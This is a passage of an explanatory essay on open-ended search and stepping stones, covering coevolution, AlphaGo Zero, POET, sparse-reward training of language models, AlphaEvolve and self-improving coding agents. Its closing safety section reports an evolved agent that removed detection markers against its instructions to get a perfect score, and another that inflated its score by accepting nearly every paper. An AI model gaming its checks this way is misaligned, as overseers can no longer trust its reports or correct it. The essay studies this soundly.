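This supports Lehman and Stanley only indirectly. The study doesn't compare ambitious goals with modest ones, and the game's scores are easy to write, since they just count correct guesses. The hard part is finding rules under which those scores keep driving improvement. This was still a problem in 2025, when *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* described the need to avoid both the collapse of one side and an equilibrium in which neither side innovates.

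### Losing every game and going round in circles

*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) reduces coevolution to games between numbers. In the simplest kind of game, the larger number wins. Suppose one population contains 3, 4 and 5, and its opponents are 8, 9 and 10. The first population loses every game and its opponents win every game, so selection can't favor 5 over 3 or 10 over 8. Both populations then change only by random mutation until their ranges overlap again.

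Researchers call this disengagement. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon ran into it repeatedly when they evolved two species of simulated creatures to compete for a box and scored only wins and losses. They fixed it by testing two creatures of the same species against the same opponent and comparing their scores. In the example above, 5 loses to 8 by three and 3 loses by five, so 5 ranks higher. This method requires a score that measures how badly a candidate lost. Other researchers have selected opponents for how well they tell learners apart, or saved tests for later if they were too hard at the time.

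Populations can also cycle without making progress. In another of Watson and Pollack's games, each player has two numbers, and two players compete only on the number in which they are closer.

| Match | Numbers compared | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) against (3, 3) | First: 4 and 3 | (4, 0) |
| (6, 1) against (4, 0) | Second: 1 and 0 | (6, 1) |
| (3, 3) against (6, 1) | Second: 3 and 1 | (3, 3) |

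A search that always keeps the winner can start at (3, 3) and return there after three matches, even though each new player beats the previous one. If the real aim is a high total, the first win makes the player worse, since the total falls from 6 to 4.

Such cycles needn't prevent progress. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analysed a search that makes a small random change to one player and accepts it if the new version beats the old. They proved that the search moves, on average, in the direction of the average winning change. In this game, some winning changes lower one of the numbers, but the average winning change raises both. By their formula, the search progresses about 41 percent as fast as it would if the game compared totals.

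If the winning changes cancel out exactly, the search wanders at random, and larger populations don't help. Funes and Pujals consider such balanced games extremely unlikely. They give an example of a game in which the simple search moves steadily towards players that lose to their own ancestors.

Testing new candidates against an archive of past champions can prevent some of this, but a candidate that beats its ancestors is not necessarily good in general. Miconi and Channon cite experiments by Nolfi and Floreano in which robots evolved against all past champions were better at beating their ancestors. In the more complex settings, these robots still tended to lose to robots evolved without the archive.

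### Why self-play worked in Go

In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaGo Zero this way, starting from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Go avoids most of the problems above. The rules determine who has won, so the score matches the goal. Even a game between two random players has a winner, so learning can begin at once. Copies of the same program each win about half their games, so neither side gets too far ahead. Stronger players usually beat weaker ones, so cycles are less of a problem.

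The training method helped too. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero searched through possible continuations, and its network learned to predict the move the search selected. The network therefore received a correction for every move as well as a result at the end of the game. A new version replaced the previous best only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 test games against it.

Even so, self-play left weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had also learned by self-play. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, yet a human amateur could beat it. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the three form the same kind of cycle as in the numbers game.

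Self-play also keeps the task fixed. The opponents get better, but they only ever play Go.

### POET

POET, a program from Uber AI Labs, evolves the task itself. Wang and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, used it in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) to produce obstacle courses and simulated two-legged robots that could cross them. Each course has its own robot, controlled by a neural network. Robots gain points for moving forward, lose a few for tilting or using their motors heavily, and lose 100 for falling. A robot solves a course if it reaches the end with at least 230 points.

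POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats three operations:

1. **New terrains.** It randomly changes terrains whose walkers score at least 200, for example by widening gaps or raising stumps. Each new terrain inherits a copy of its parent's walker. POET discards the terrain if this walker scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and gives priority to the most unusual of the rest.
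2. **Practice.** It improves each walker on its own terrain by trying 512 slightly different networks and shifting the weights towards the better ones.
3. **Transfers.** It tries walkers on each other's terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident, either immediately or after one round of practice, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

The lower limit of 50 lets POET keep terrains that no walker can solve yet. An earlier method by Brant and Stanley evolved mazes together with maze-solving robots. It kept a maze only if some current robot could solve it, and mazes could become harder only by drifting.

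In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which worked well enough that it never learned to stand. POET copied it to a new terrain with small stumps, where the copy kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the standing walker back to the flat ground, where it went on to score 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of practice. The harder terrain was a stepping stone to a better solution on the easier one, whereas a designer would normally start with the easier terrain.

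### Trying POET's terrains without POET

Wang and colleagues took five of these terrains, all of which POET had solved, and tested whether a walker could learn each one directly with the same practice method and scoring formula. They ran the test five times on each terrain.

| Terrain | Best score in five direct runs (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
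| Large downward steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

The walkers learned to move forward and then stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because they would lose 100 points if they fell. Suppose a walker with 20 points would finish with 230 if it cleared a gap and drop to −80 if it fell. Jumping raises its expected score only if it succeeds at least about one time in three. A beginner succeeds less often, so it scores higher on average by standing still.

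Wang and colleagues also tried training the walker on a hand-made series of terrains leading to each target. The series began with flat ground, and each new terrain kept each obstacle setting the same or moved it one step closer to the target. The walker moved to the next terrain once it scored 200. Each attempt got as much training as POET had spent on the line of terrains leading to that target. With five attempts per target, this method often solved the easiest of three groups of targets but failed on the two harder groups.

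In a third comparison, POET ran three times without transfers and solved no terrains in the hardest group, whereas ordinary POET solved some. In ordinary runs, POET tried walkers from other terrains on a terrain roughly 19,000 times, and about half of those attempts led to a replacement.

### Enhanced POET

The original POET eventually ran out of new terrains because it could only adjust a few settings, such as gap width. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) therefore generates the ground with the kind of network that generated Picbreeder's images. The network takes a horizontal position as input and outputs the height of the ground there, so it can produce terrain of almost any shape.

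Enhanced POET also needed a new way to judge whether a terrain was novel, since there was no longer a short list of settings to compare. It tests all its walkers on each terrain and compares their rankings across terrains. If three walkers finish in the same order on two terrains, the distance between the terrains is zero, however different they look. But a walker that keeps one leg raised may come last on flat ground and first among high stumps. If the stumps reverse the order of all three walkers, the ranks change from (0.5, 0, −0.5) to (−0.5, 0, 0.5), a distance of about 1.4. This measure needed 82 percent more computation than the hand-written one on the original terrains, but it requires no description of what makes terrains differ.

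Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting new terrains that were neither too easy nor too hard for every walker produced so far and that POET later solved. The count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds with the original POET but was still rising after 60,000 with Enhanced POET, a run that took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

The researchers repeated the controls on 15 terrains, one each from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. This time they tested two learning methods, training each both directly on the final terrain and on a series of terrains that began flat and reached the final shape in 50 equal steps. These methods solved some of the early terrains but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. Neither method solved any of the late terrains when trained on them directly.

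### What the controls prove

In both studies, as in the Picbreeder experiment, the researchers chose their targets from past successes, so POET's success rate on them had to be 100 percent. Suppose two equally good methods each solve a random tenth of all hard terrains. On a sample of terrains that the first method solved, it scores 100 percent and the second method scores about 10 percent.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to choose the targets afterwards, because POET doesn't aim at a goal set in advance and can't guarantee reaching one. A fairer test would be to choose difficult terrains before any runs and count how many each method solved. Without that test, the results show only that POET can reach some terrains that the other methods can't, not that it is a better way to reach a particular one.

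The practice budgets also leave out much of POET's work. Each hand-made series got as much practice as one line of terrains, but POET was training up to 20 walkers at a time, with no way to tell in advance which line would succeed. Counting the whole run toward one terrain would also be unfair, because the run solved many others.

The comparison between ordinary POET and a version without transfers is more convincing, because neither had to solve the other's terrains. Wang and colleagues drew 3,000 difficult terrains at random and measured how close each version had come to them. Ordinary POET came significantly closer, so transfers helped.

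The direct runs also help to show whether a failure comes from the score or from the starting point. The same scoring formula that left beginners standing in front of a gap worked for walkers that had first learned on other terrains. This is good evidence for stepping stones, but not for giving up objectives, because every walker in POET had an ordinary objective and the program changed only the terrain on which the walker pursued it.

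The failure of the two hand-made series is also some evidence that designers don't know the right order of tasks. But a better series might have worked, since both of these only made the terrain harder and never let a walker return to easier terrain with a new skill.

### Tasks written by language models

POET can invent only terrains, but a language model can write code for many kinds of task, including the rules that decide when a learner has succeeded. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads descriptions of tasks that a simulated robot has already learned or failed to learn, proposes another, and writes the program for it. A language model also judges whether the new task is interestingly different from similar ones in the archive. If it is, the robot trains on it, and the result guides the next proposal.

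The model's judgement replaces a formula for novelty but may not match a person's. When language models bred Picbreeder images, their choices were less varied than people's. The code can also define success wrongly, which brings back the problem of writing a good score for each new task.

Difficulty is easier to measure. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model both to propose programming problems and to solve them, with a computer checking the answers. The proposer's reward is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of attempts that solve the problem, or zero if every attempt fails. A problem solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved every time earns zero. This resembles POET's limits of 50 and 300, but it favours the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve.

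A task's success rate doesn't show whether there is anything to learn. Guessing the result of a hidden coin toss, for example, would have a success rate of 50 percent forever. Rewarding novelty has a similar weakness, known as the noisy TV problem, because random noise always looks new. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, discuss a proposal by Hughes and colleagues that an open-ended system should produce things that are both novel and learnable. Testing learnability directly would require checking whether practice improves the success rate, which takes more computation than making a few attempts.

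Momennejad and Raileanu also argue that existing systems mostly reuse whole skills in similar situations instead of breaking those skills into parts that could work elsewhere. Enhanced POET's walkers fit this criticism, since they tended to specialise in particular terrains. The program had solved a wide range of obstacle courses by the end of a run, but with many different walkers.

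## Language models trained on final results or used to evolve programs

The robots and walkers in most of these experiments began with random or untrained networks. A large language model has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including worked solutions, computer code and proofs, so its first attempts at a difficult task are often sensible and sometimes correct. This removes the stepping-stone problem for many tasks, but not for tasks so hard that the model never succeeds.

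### Groups of attempts that all fail

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming with an outcome reward. The model writes a solution, a program checks the final answer or runs the code, and the reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts each problem several times, and the program compares the attempts with one another. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

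*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ is the group's average reward, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

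When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For groups of 16:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups in which all 16 fail | Average number of groups until one contains a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 6.7 |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 63 |
| 0.0001 | 99.84% | 625 |

Language models trained on final results also face the bootstrap problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model. Usually only some of the problems are this hard. *AutoScaffold* (2026) describes a system in which an AI teacher adjusts the hints given to a smaller model. In one block of 2,560 problems, the smaller model failed every attempt at 575 and solved every attempt at 156, so it learned nothing from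 28.6 percent of the problems.

*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026) tested whether training on other problems would eventually let a model solve the hardest ones. It used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 2,000 competition problems. The model initially failed 147 of them in all 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of ordinary training on the full set, it still failed more than three quarters of the 147 in all eight attempts.

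### Partial credit, easier problems and partial solutions

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got a model past this barrier by temporarily changing its reward. They adapted a puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a new programming language for it so that the model couldn't have seen the solutions before. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept tapes that contained a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training it with a pass-or-fail reward didn't help.

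Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no complete solutions. This is unsurprising, since a factory that accepts every tape passes all the tests in which the right answer is to accept. After the researchers switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the share of programs that passed every test stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent.

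The partial score was a poor definition of success, but it only had to make the first successes slightly more common. With 768 attempts per step, fewer than 1 percent of steps contain a success if one program in 100,000 is fully correct, but more than half do if one in 1,000 is. Nelson and Grant's temporary travel score served the same purpose, helping their robots until some could win games. This approach doesn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the partial score rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

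Easier problems can also help, if they require the right skill. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small model a map with ten roads leading out from a centre, each ten places long, and asked for the route to the end of one road. The model never succeeded. The researchers tried four training methods, including three meant to cope better with rare rewards, and all four failed.

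Two of these methods reward intermediate steps, but value each step by how often attempts that continue from it reach the right answer. If no attempt succeeds, every step gets a value of zero. When Prakash and Buvanesh used a more capable model to judge the steps, about half of the steps received a useful signal, but the model being trained often began repeating words or characters and still never solved the task.

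They then kept the ordinary outcome reward and replaced half of the training maps with easier ones:

| Easier maps | Did the model learn the hard maps? | What it learned from the easier maps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 roads, 5 places long | Yes | To search along several roads |
| 2 roads, 5 places long | No | To try two roads and then answer |
| 5 roads, 2 places long | No | To look up the answer without searching |

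Sun and colleagues found the same with their puzzles. They trained the model on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty before the target family. Training on pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete success on the target, but training on number-comparison puzzles did not. An easier task is therefore not always a stepping stone. In both studies, the researchers could explain afterwards why one task helped and another didn't, but a designer has to choose a task before training.

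A third remedy is to start the model partway through a solution, as in the peg experiment, where the robot first held the peg and later had to find it. Zhu and Han had a stronger model write out solutions to the 147 problems in steps, and showed the small model some of them:

| Share of the solution shown | Chance of at least one success in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 34.0% |
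| Half | 53.6% |
| Three quarters | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

Their training method gradually removes this help. For each problem, the program records a limit: the least help with which the model has solved it in at least half of its attempts. The next time the problem comes up, the model gets a random amount of help between none and that limit. A success with less help lowers the limit permanently, and a failure leaves it unchanged.

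Training on 128 of the hardest problems in this way gave an average score of 47.3 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 44.3 percent after ordinary training on all 2,000. On 22 separate problems that the model couldn't initially solve, this method raised its score from 0.6 to 31.8 percent, while ordinary training raised it to 23.9 percent. But Zhu and Han had to drop 11 of the original problems because the stronger model couldn't solve them either. *POPE* (2026) uses the openings of existing solutions, including human-written ones, for the same purpose. Because these methods teach a model what another model or a person already knows, they can't help with a problem that nobody has solved.

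Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, removed the need for a solution. They chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. One copy of the model, the teacher, wrote practice problems for another copy, the student, and earned a reward when the student improved on the hard problems. The student learned from these practice problems even though the teacher couldn't solve the hard ones. The researchers also found that the clarity and structure of a practice problem mattered more than whether its answer was correct.

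*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) describes a related method that doesn't need correct answers. The model writes easier versions of a hard problem and keeps those it answers consistently. A teacher copy of the model then gets the hard problem with these worked examples, while a student copy gets only the hard problem and learns from the teacher.

These results weaken Lehman and Stanley's premise that nobody knows the stepping stones in advance. A language model can propose useful ones without knowing the solution, at least in school and competition mathematics. But many textbooks already arrange such problems from easy to hard, so the model may be drawing on stepping stones that people have already found.

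### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics also provides the best evidence that search can reach ambitious goals chosen in advance. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

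In the Picbreeder and POET experiments, the researchers picked their targets from past successes. These results avoid that weakness because the problems were posed before the model attempted them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which means it solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent. The model pursued explicit objectives and reached some that mathematicians had long failed to reach.

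The final check can't have supplied the intermediate steps, because it only marks a proof "valid" or "invalid", so a proof with one small gap gets the same score as a page of nonsense. Those steps could have come from several other places.

The mathematical literature is one source of stepping stones. Mathematicians developed many of its methods for other problems, and a model that has learned them can combine them in new ways. This fits Stanley's point that people pursuing different goals create stepping stones for one another. But it also shows that aiming at a particular goal can work well once enough stepping stones exist.

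Training on easier problems may also provide stepping stones. In Zhu and Han's experiment, a small model learned to solve some problems that it had initially failed 64 times, even though its reward depended only on final answers.

The model can also explore within a single attempt by trying an approach, reaching a contradiction and going back to try something else before it answers. Nothing scores its abandoned approaches until the attempt ends, so, unlike most evolutionary searches, it can pass through unpromising ideas without being penalized. Mathematics makes this easier because a proof divides into smaller claims, each of which can be checked exactly, though the check doesn't show whether a true claim will be useful.

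The literature, the easier problems and the exploration within an attempt could also help with goals that have no exact check, such as a good theory of history or a fair tax system. But an outcome reward for such a goal needs a judge, and training then favours whatever the judge accepts, including persuasive mistakes. Success in mathematics is evidence against the claim that ambitious goals give a search no guidance, but it provides little evidence about goals that are hard to define, because the mathematical problems all had precise definitions of success.

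### AlphaEvolve

Many practical goals fall between a proof and a tax system. Nobody can say what the best possible program for a task looks like, but a computer can measure how well a given program works. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system from Google DeepMind that evolves programs for problems of this kind. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which runs each program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four operations:

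1. It selects some of the better programs found so far.
2. It shows them to a language model and asks for a changed version.
3. It runs the new program and scores it.
4. It stores the program and its score for later use.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator the "fitness function". The main difference from older evolutionary search is that a language model makes the changes. The search on the 100-switch lock was slow to cross wide valleys because it flipped switches at random. A language model can change many lines of code at once and can, to some extent, choose changes that belong together, so it may cross in one step a valley that would take random mutation many steps.

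The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers). The ordinary method needs 64 multiplications, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 shortcut twice reduces this to 49. *AlphaEvolve* reports a method that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. Google DeepMind (2025) says the AlphaEvolve system has also found new solutions to open mathematical problems.

The language model supplies better mutations, but people still have to work out what the evaluator should measure, which can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. Some requirements became clear only when early results violated them.

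Other researchers have tested which parts of such a system matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares a full version of a similar open-source system with a simpler evolutionary search and with repeated requests that always show the model the same starting program. One task was to fit circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With 32 circles, only the full version beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26, the simpler search matched the full version but needed more than twice as many evaluations. Further tests showed that MAP-Elites, which the full version uses to store programs, was one of the parts it needed to beat AlphaEvolve.

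Keeping a varied store of past programs is not enough if the search ignores quality when choosing from it. In *DeltaEvolve* (2026), performance collapsed when an AlphaEvolve-style search showed the model randomly chosen past programs, even though their scores were visible. The search still depended on its objective function, mainly to choose which examples to show the model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

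AlphaEvolve improves programs that solve a user's problem. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to the program that makes the improvements. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

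The system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The language model never changes. In each round, the system selects an agent from its archive, and that agent studies its failures on a programming benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the changed agent still runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, whatever its score. Agents with higher scores or fewer offspring are more likely to be selected, but every agent has some chance.

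After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python software, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share solved rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned to edit individual lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best. These improvements also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the first agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent.

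Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the archive preserved stepping stones. They may be right, but the scores are noisy. If an agent solves 40 percent of tasks on average, its score will vary by about 6 percentage points from one set of 60 tasks to another by chance, so a small drop may not be real. Nobody reversed the changes made in those two rounds to see whether the later improvements depended on them, as Lenski and colleagues did with the harmful mutation before EQU.

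Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without the archive, and it did worse on both benchmarks. But this version always continued from its latest working agent, even when that agent was worse than its parent, so the comparison removed selection as well as the archive. A harder test would compare the archive with a search that always continues from the best agent so far.

A comparison with another system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), comes closer to that test, since Zhang and colleagues describe SICA as a hill-climbing approach. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA from the same starting agent. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 32 and SICA's solved 30, although SICA broke down before using half of its budget. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 27.1 percent and SICA 25.4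 percent, a difference of about one task. The evidence that an archive beats hill climbing on these tasks is therefore weak.

### When a good agent has poor descendants

Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent's benchmark score predicts how well its descendants perform. In the family trees that the systems had produced, they compared the score used to select each agent with the best average result among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, it was 0.44 and 0.27, respectively. The highest correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in descendants' results.

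This problem is milder than deception in the narrow sense. The correlations are positive, so a higher score doesn't generally lead the search away from better agents, but it is of little help in choosing which agent to build on.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by the results of its whole lineage, meaning the agent and all its descendants so far:

lineage score = tests passed by the lineage / all tests taken by the lineage

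Suppose two agents and three children of each have taken 60 tests apiece.

| | Passed by the agent | Passed by its children | Agent's own score | Lineage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 24, 24, 24 | 50% | 42.5% |
| Agent B | 24 | 30, 33, 33 | 40% | 50% |

Selection by benchmark score favours A, while selection by lineage favours B because its children have improved on it. Wang and colleagues found a correlation between the lineage score and the best descendant's result of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To keep the test fair, they excluded the branch containing the best descendant when calculating the lineage score.

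The new system's best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, two more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, and used less than half the computing time. Much of the time saved may come from other changes, since the system also tests agents one task at a time and stops testing the weak ones early. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the success rate rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent.

The lineage score can identify a stepping stone only after some of its descendants have done well. An agent with no descendants is its own entire lineage, so its lineage score is just its benchmark score. The method gives each agent a chance to have offspring and then uses their results, which works only if the program keeps mediocre agents long enough.

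### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's failures into a proposed improvement, and agents can't change it. The system's design also assumes that an agent that gets better at the task gets better at improving itself. That is plausible for coding, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers, for example, may not get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program, and lets that program edit both.

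They tested this on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. Each version ran five times for 100 rounds. The table gives the median results on new tasks:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Archive, but a fixed procedure for making changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |

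The scores of zero exaggerate the differences. The starting agent scored zero on papers because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Judging from notes that one agent kept during a run, conferences had accepted about half of the papers in its sample, so an agent that learned the format and accepted everything would have scored about 0.5. The versions that stayed at zero had mostly failed to learn the format. As in the earlier study, the version without an archive also kept every change, good or bad.

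In the robot task, the agents wrote objective functions, or rewards, that taught a robot to walk forward during evolution. In the final test, they had to write one that would make it raise its body as high as possible. The obvious reward, the height of the body, scored 0.348 because the robot learned only to stand tall. The evolved agents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump. A language model can therefore sometimes write a reward that helps the robot get past a local optimum where rewarding height directly leaves it stuck. The researchers could tell that the new reward was better because height is easy to measure.

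Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the ability to make improvements carried over to a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the evolved procedure for making changes and ran it for 50 rounds. It raised the score from zero to about 0.62, while the original procedure made no improvement in the median run. But when they let the whole system keep evolving for 200 rounds, it reached 0.61 from scratch and 0.64 from the evolved agents, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier evolution gave the system a faster start but did not clearly raise the score it could reach.

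Later systems use the same design. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used two agents to evolve optimisation methods. One edits the method, and the other edits both agents' instructions. Yu and colleagues report that the evolved methods beat existing ones on three kinds of problem. They score each method by the fraction of the gap it closes between the starting value and the best possible one, so reducing a value from 100 to 20 when the minimum is 0 scores 0.8. This requires knowing the minimum, which is possible for artificial test problems but not for most ambitious ones. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the exploration rules in Dream-RSI, another 2026 system, change but the coding agent doesn't.

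### Safety when nobody states the end point

Dropping the objective carries little risk when the result is a picture or a robot in a simulated maze, but it is more serious when the result is a capable AI system. A stated objective, even a poor one, gives people something to test the system against and some idea of when to stop. A search that keeps whatever is new or promising provides neither, and its results are hard to predict because it is useful for producing surprises. *Hyperagents* cites a 2020 paper by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman whose title describes this as a tension "between control and creativity".

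The self-improving systems built so far keep many stepping stones, but each still has a fixed benchmark. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues warn that a benchmark may leave out properties such as safety. Each generation could then drift further from what people want while its score rises.

One of their own experiments gives a small example. They used the system to reduce a fault in which agents reported running tools, such as software tests, that they had never run. The scoring program detected this by checking for markers that an agent's code printed whenever it used a tool. One evolved agent reached a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, which disabled the detector without fixing the fault.

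Scores can also rise for less dramatic reasons. One agent in the *Hyperagents* experiments accepted 94 percent of the papers and judged 52 percent of them correctly. An agent could do almost as well without reading the papers, so the rise from the starting agent's score of zero overstates the progress.

Human selection could catch some of these failures. Someone reading the agent's code could have seen that the markers were missing, much as people noticed warning signs in Woolley and Stanley's mazes. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or roughly six a day, which a person could review. A system a thousand times faster would produce about 6,000 a day. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues expect that such systems could change faster than people can check them. Human judges also have preferences, so an agent could learn to look good to them.

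Another option is to limit what an agent may do while pursuing a goal. *RLVP* (2026) proposes rewarding a coding agent for the final result while penalising actions that a program can detect, such as running destructive commands or editing the tests. Such limits cover only the misconduct that somebody thought of, but they are often easier to write than a score for an ambitious goal, since forbidding an agent to edit the tests doesn't require knowing how to reach the goal. The penalties also still distinguish between attempts when all of them fail, because some failed attempts break the rules and others don't.

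Both teams ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. They also kept the benchmark and the main rules for selecting parents out of the code that the agents could edit. *Hyperagents* gives safety as one reason for this, but it also suggests letting future systems change these parts and reports early experiments in which agents modified how parents were selected. The missing markers are a reason for caution because the scoring program, though out of the agent's reach, relied on evidence from code that the agent could edit.
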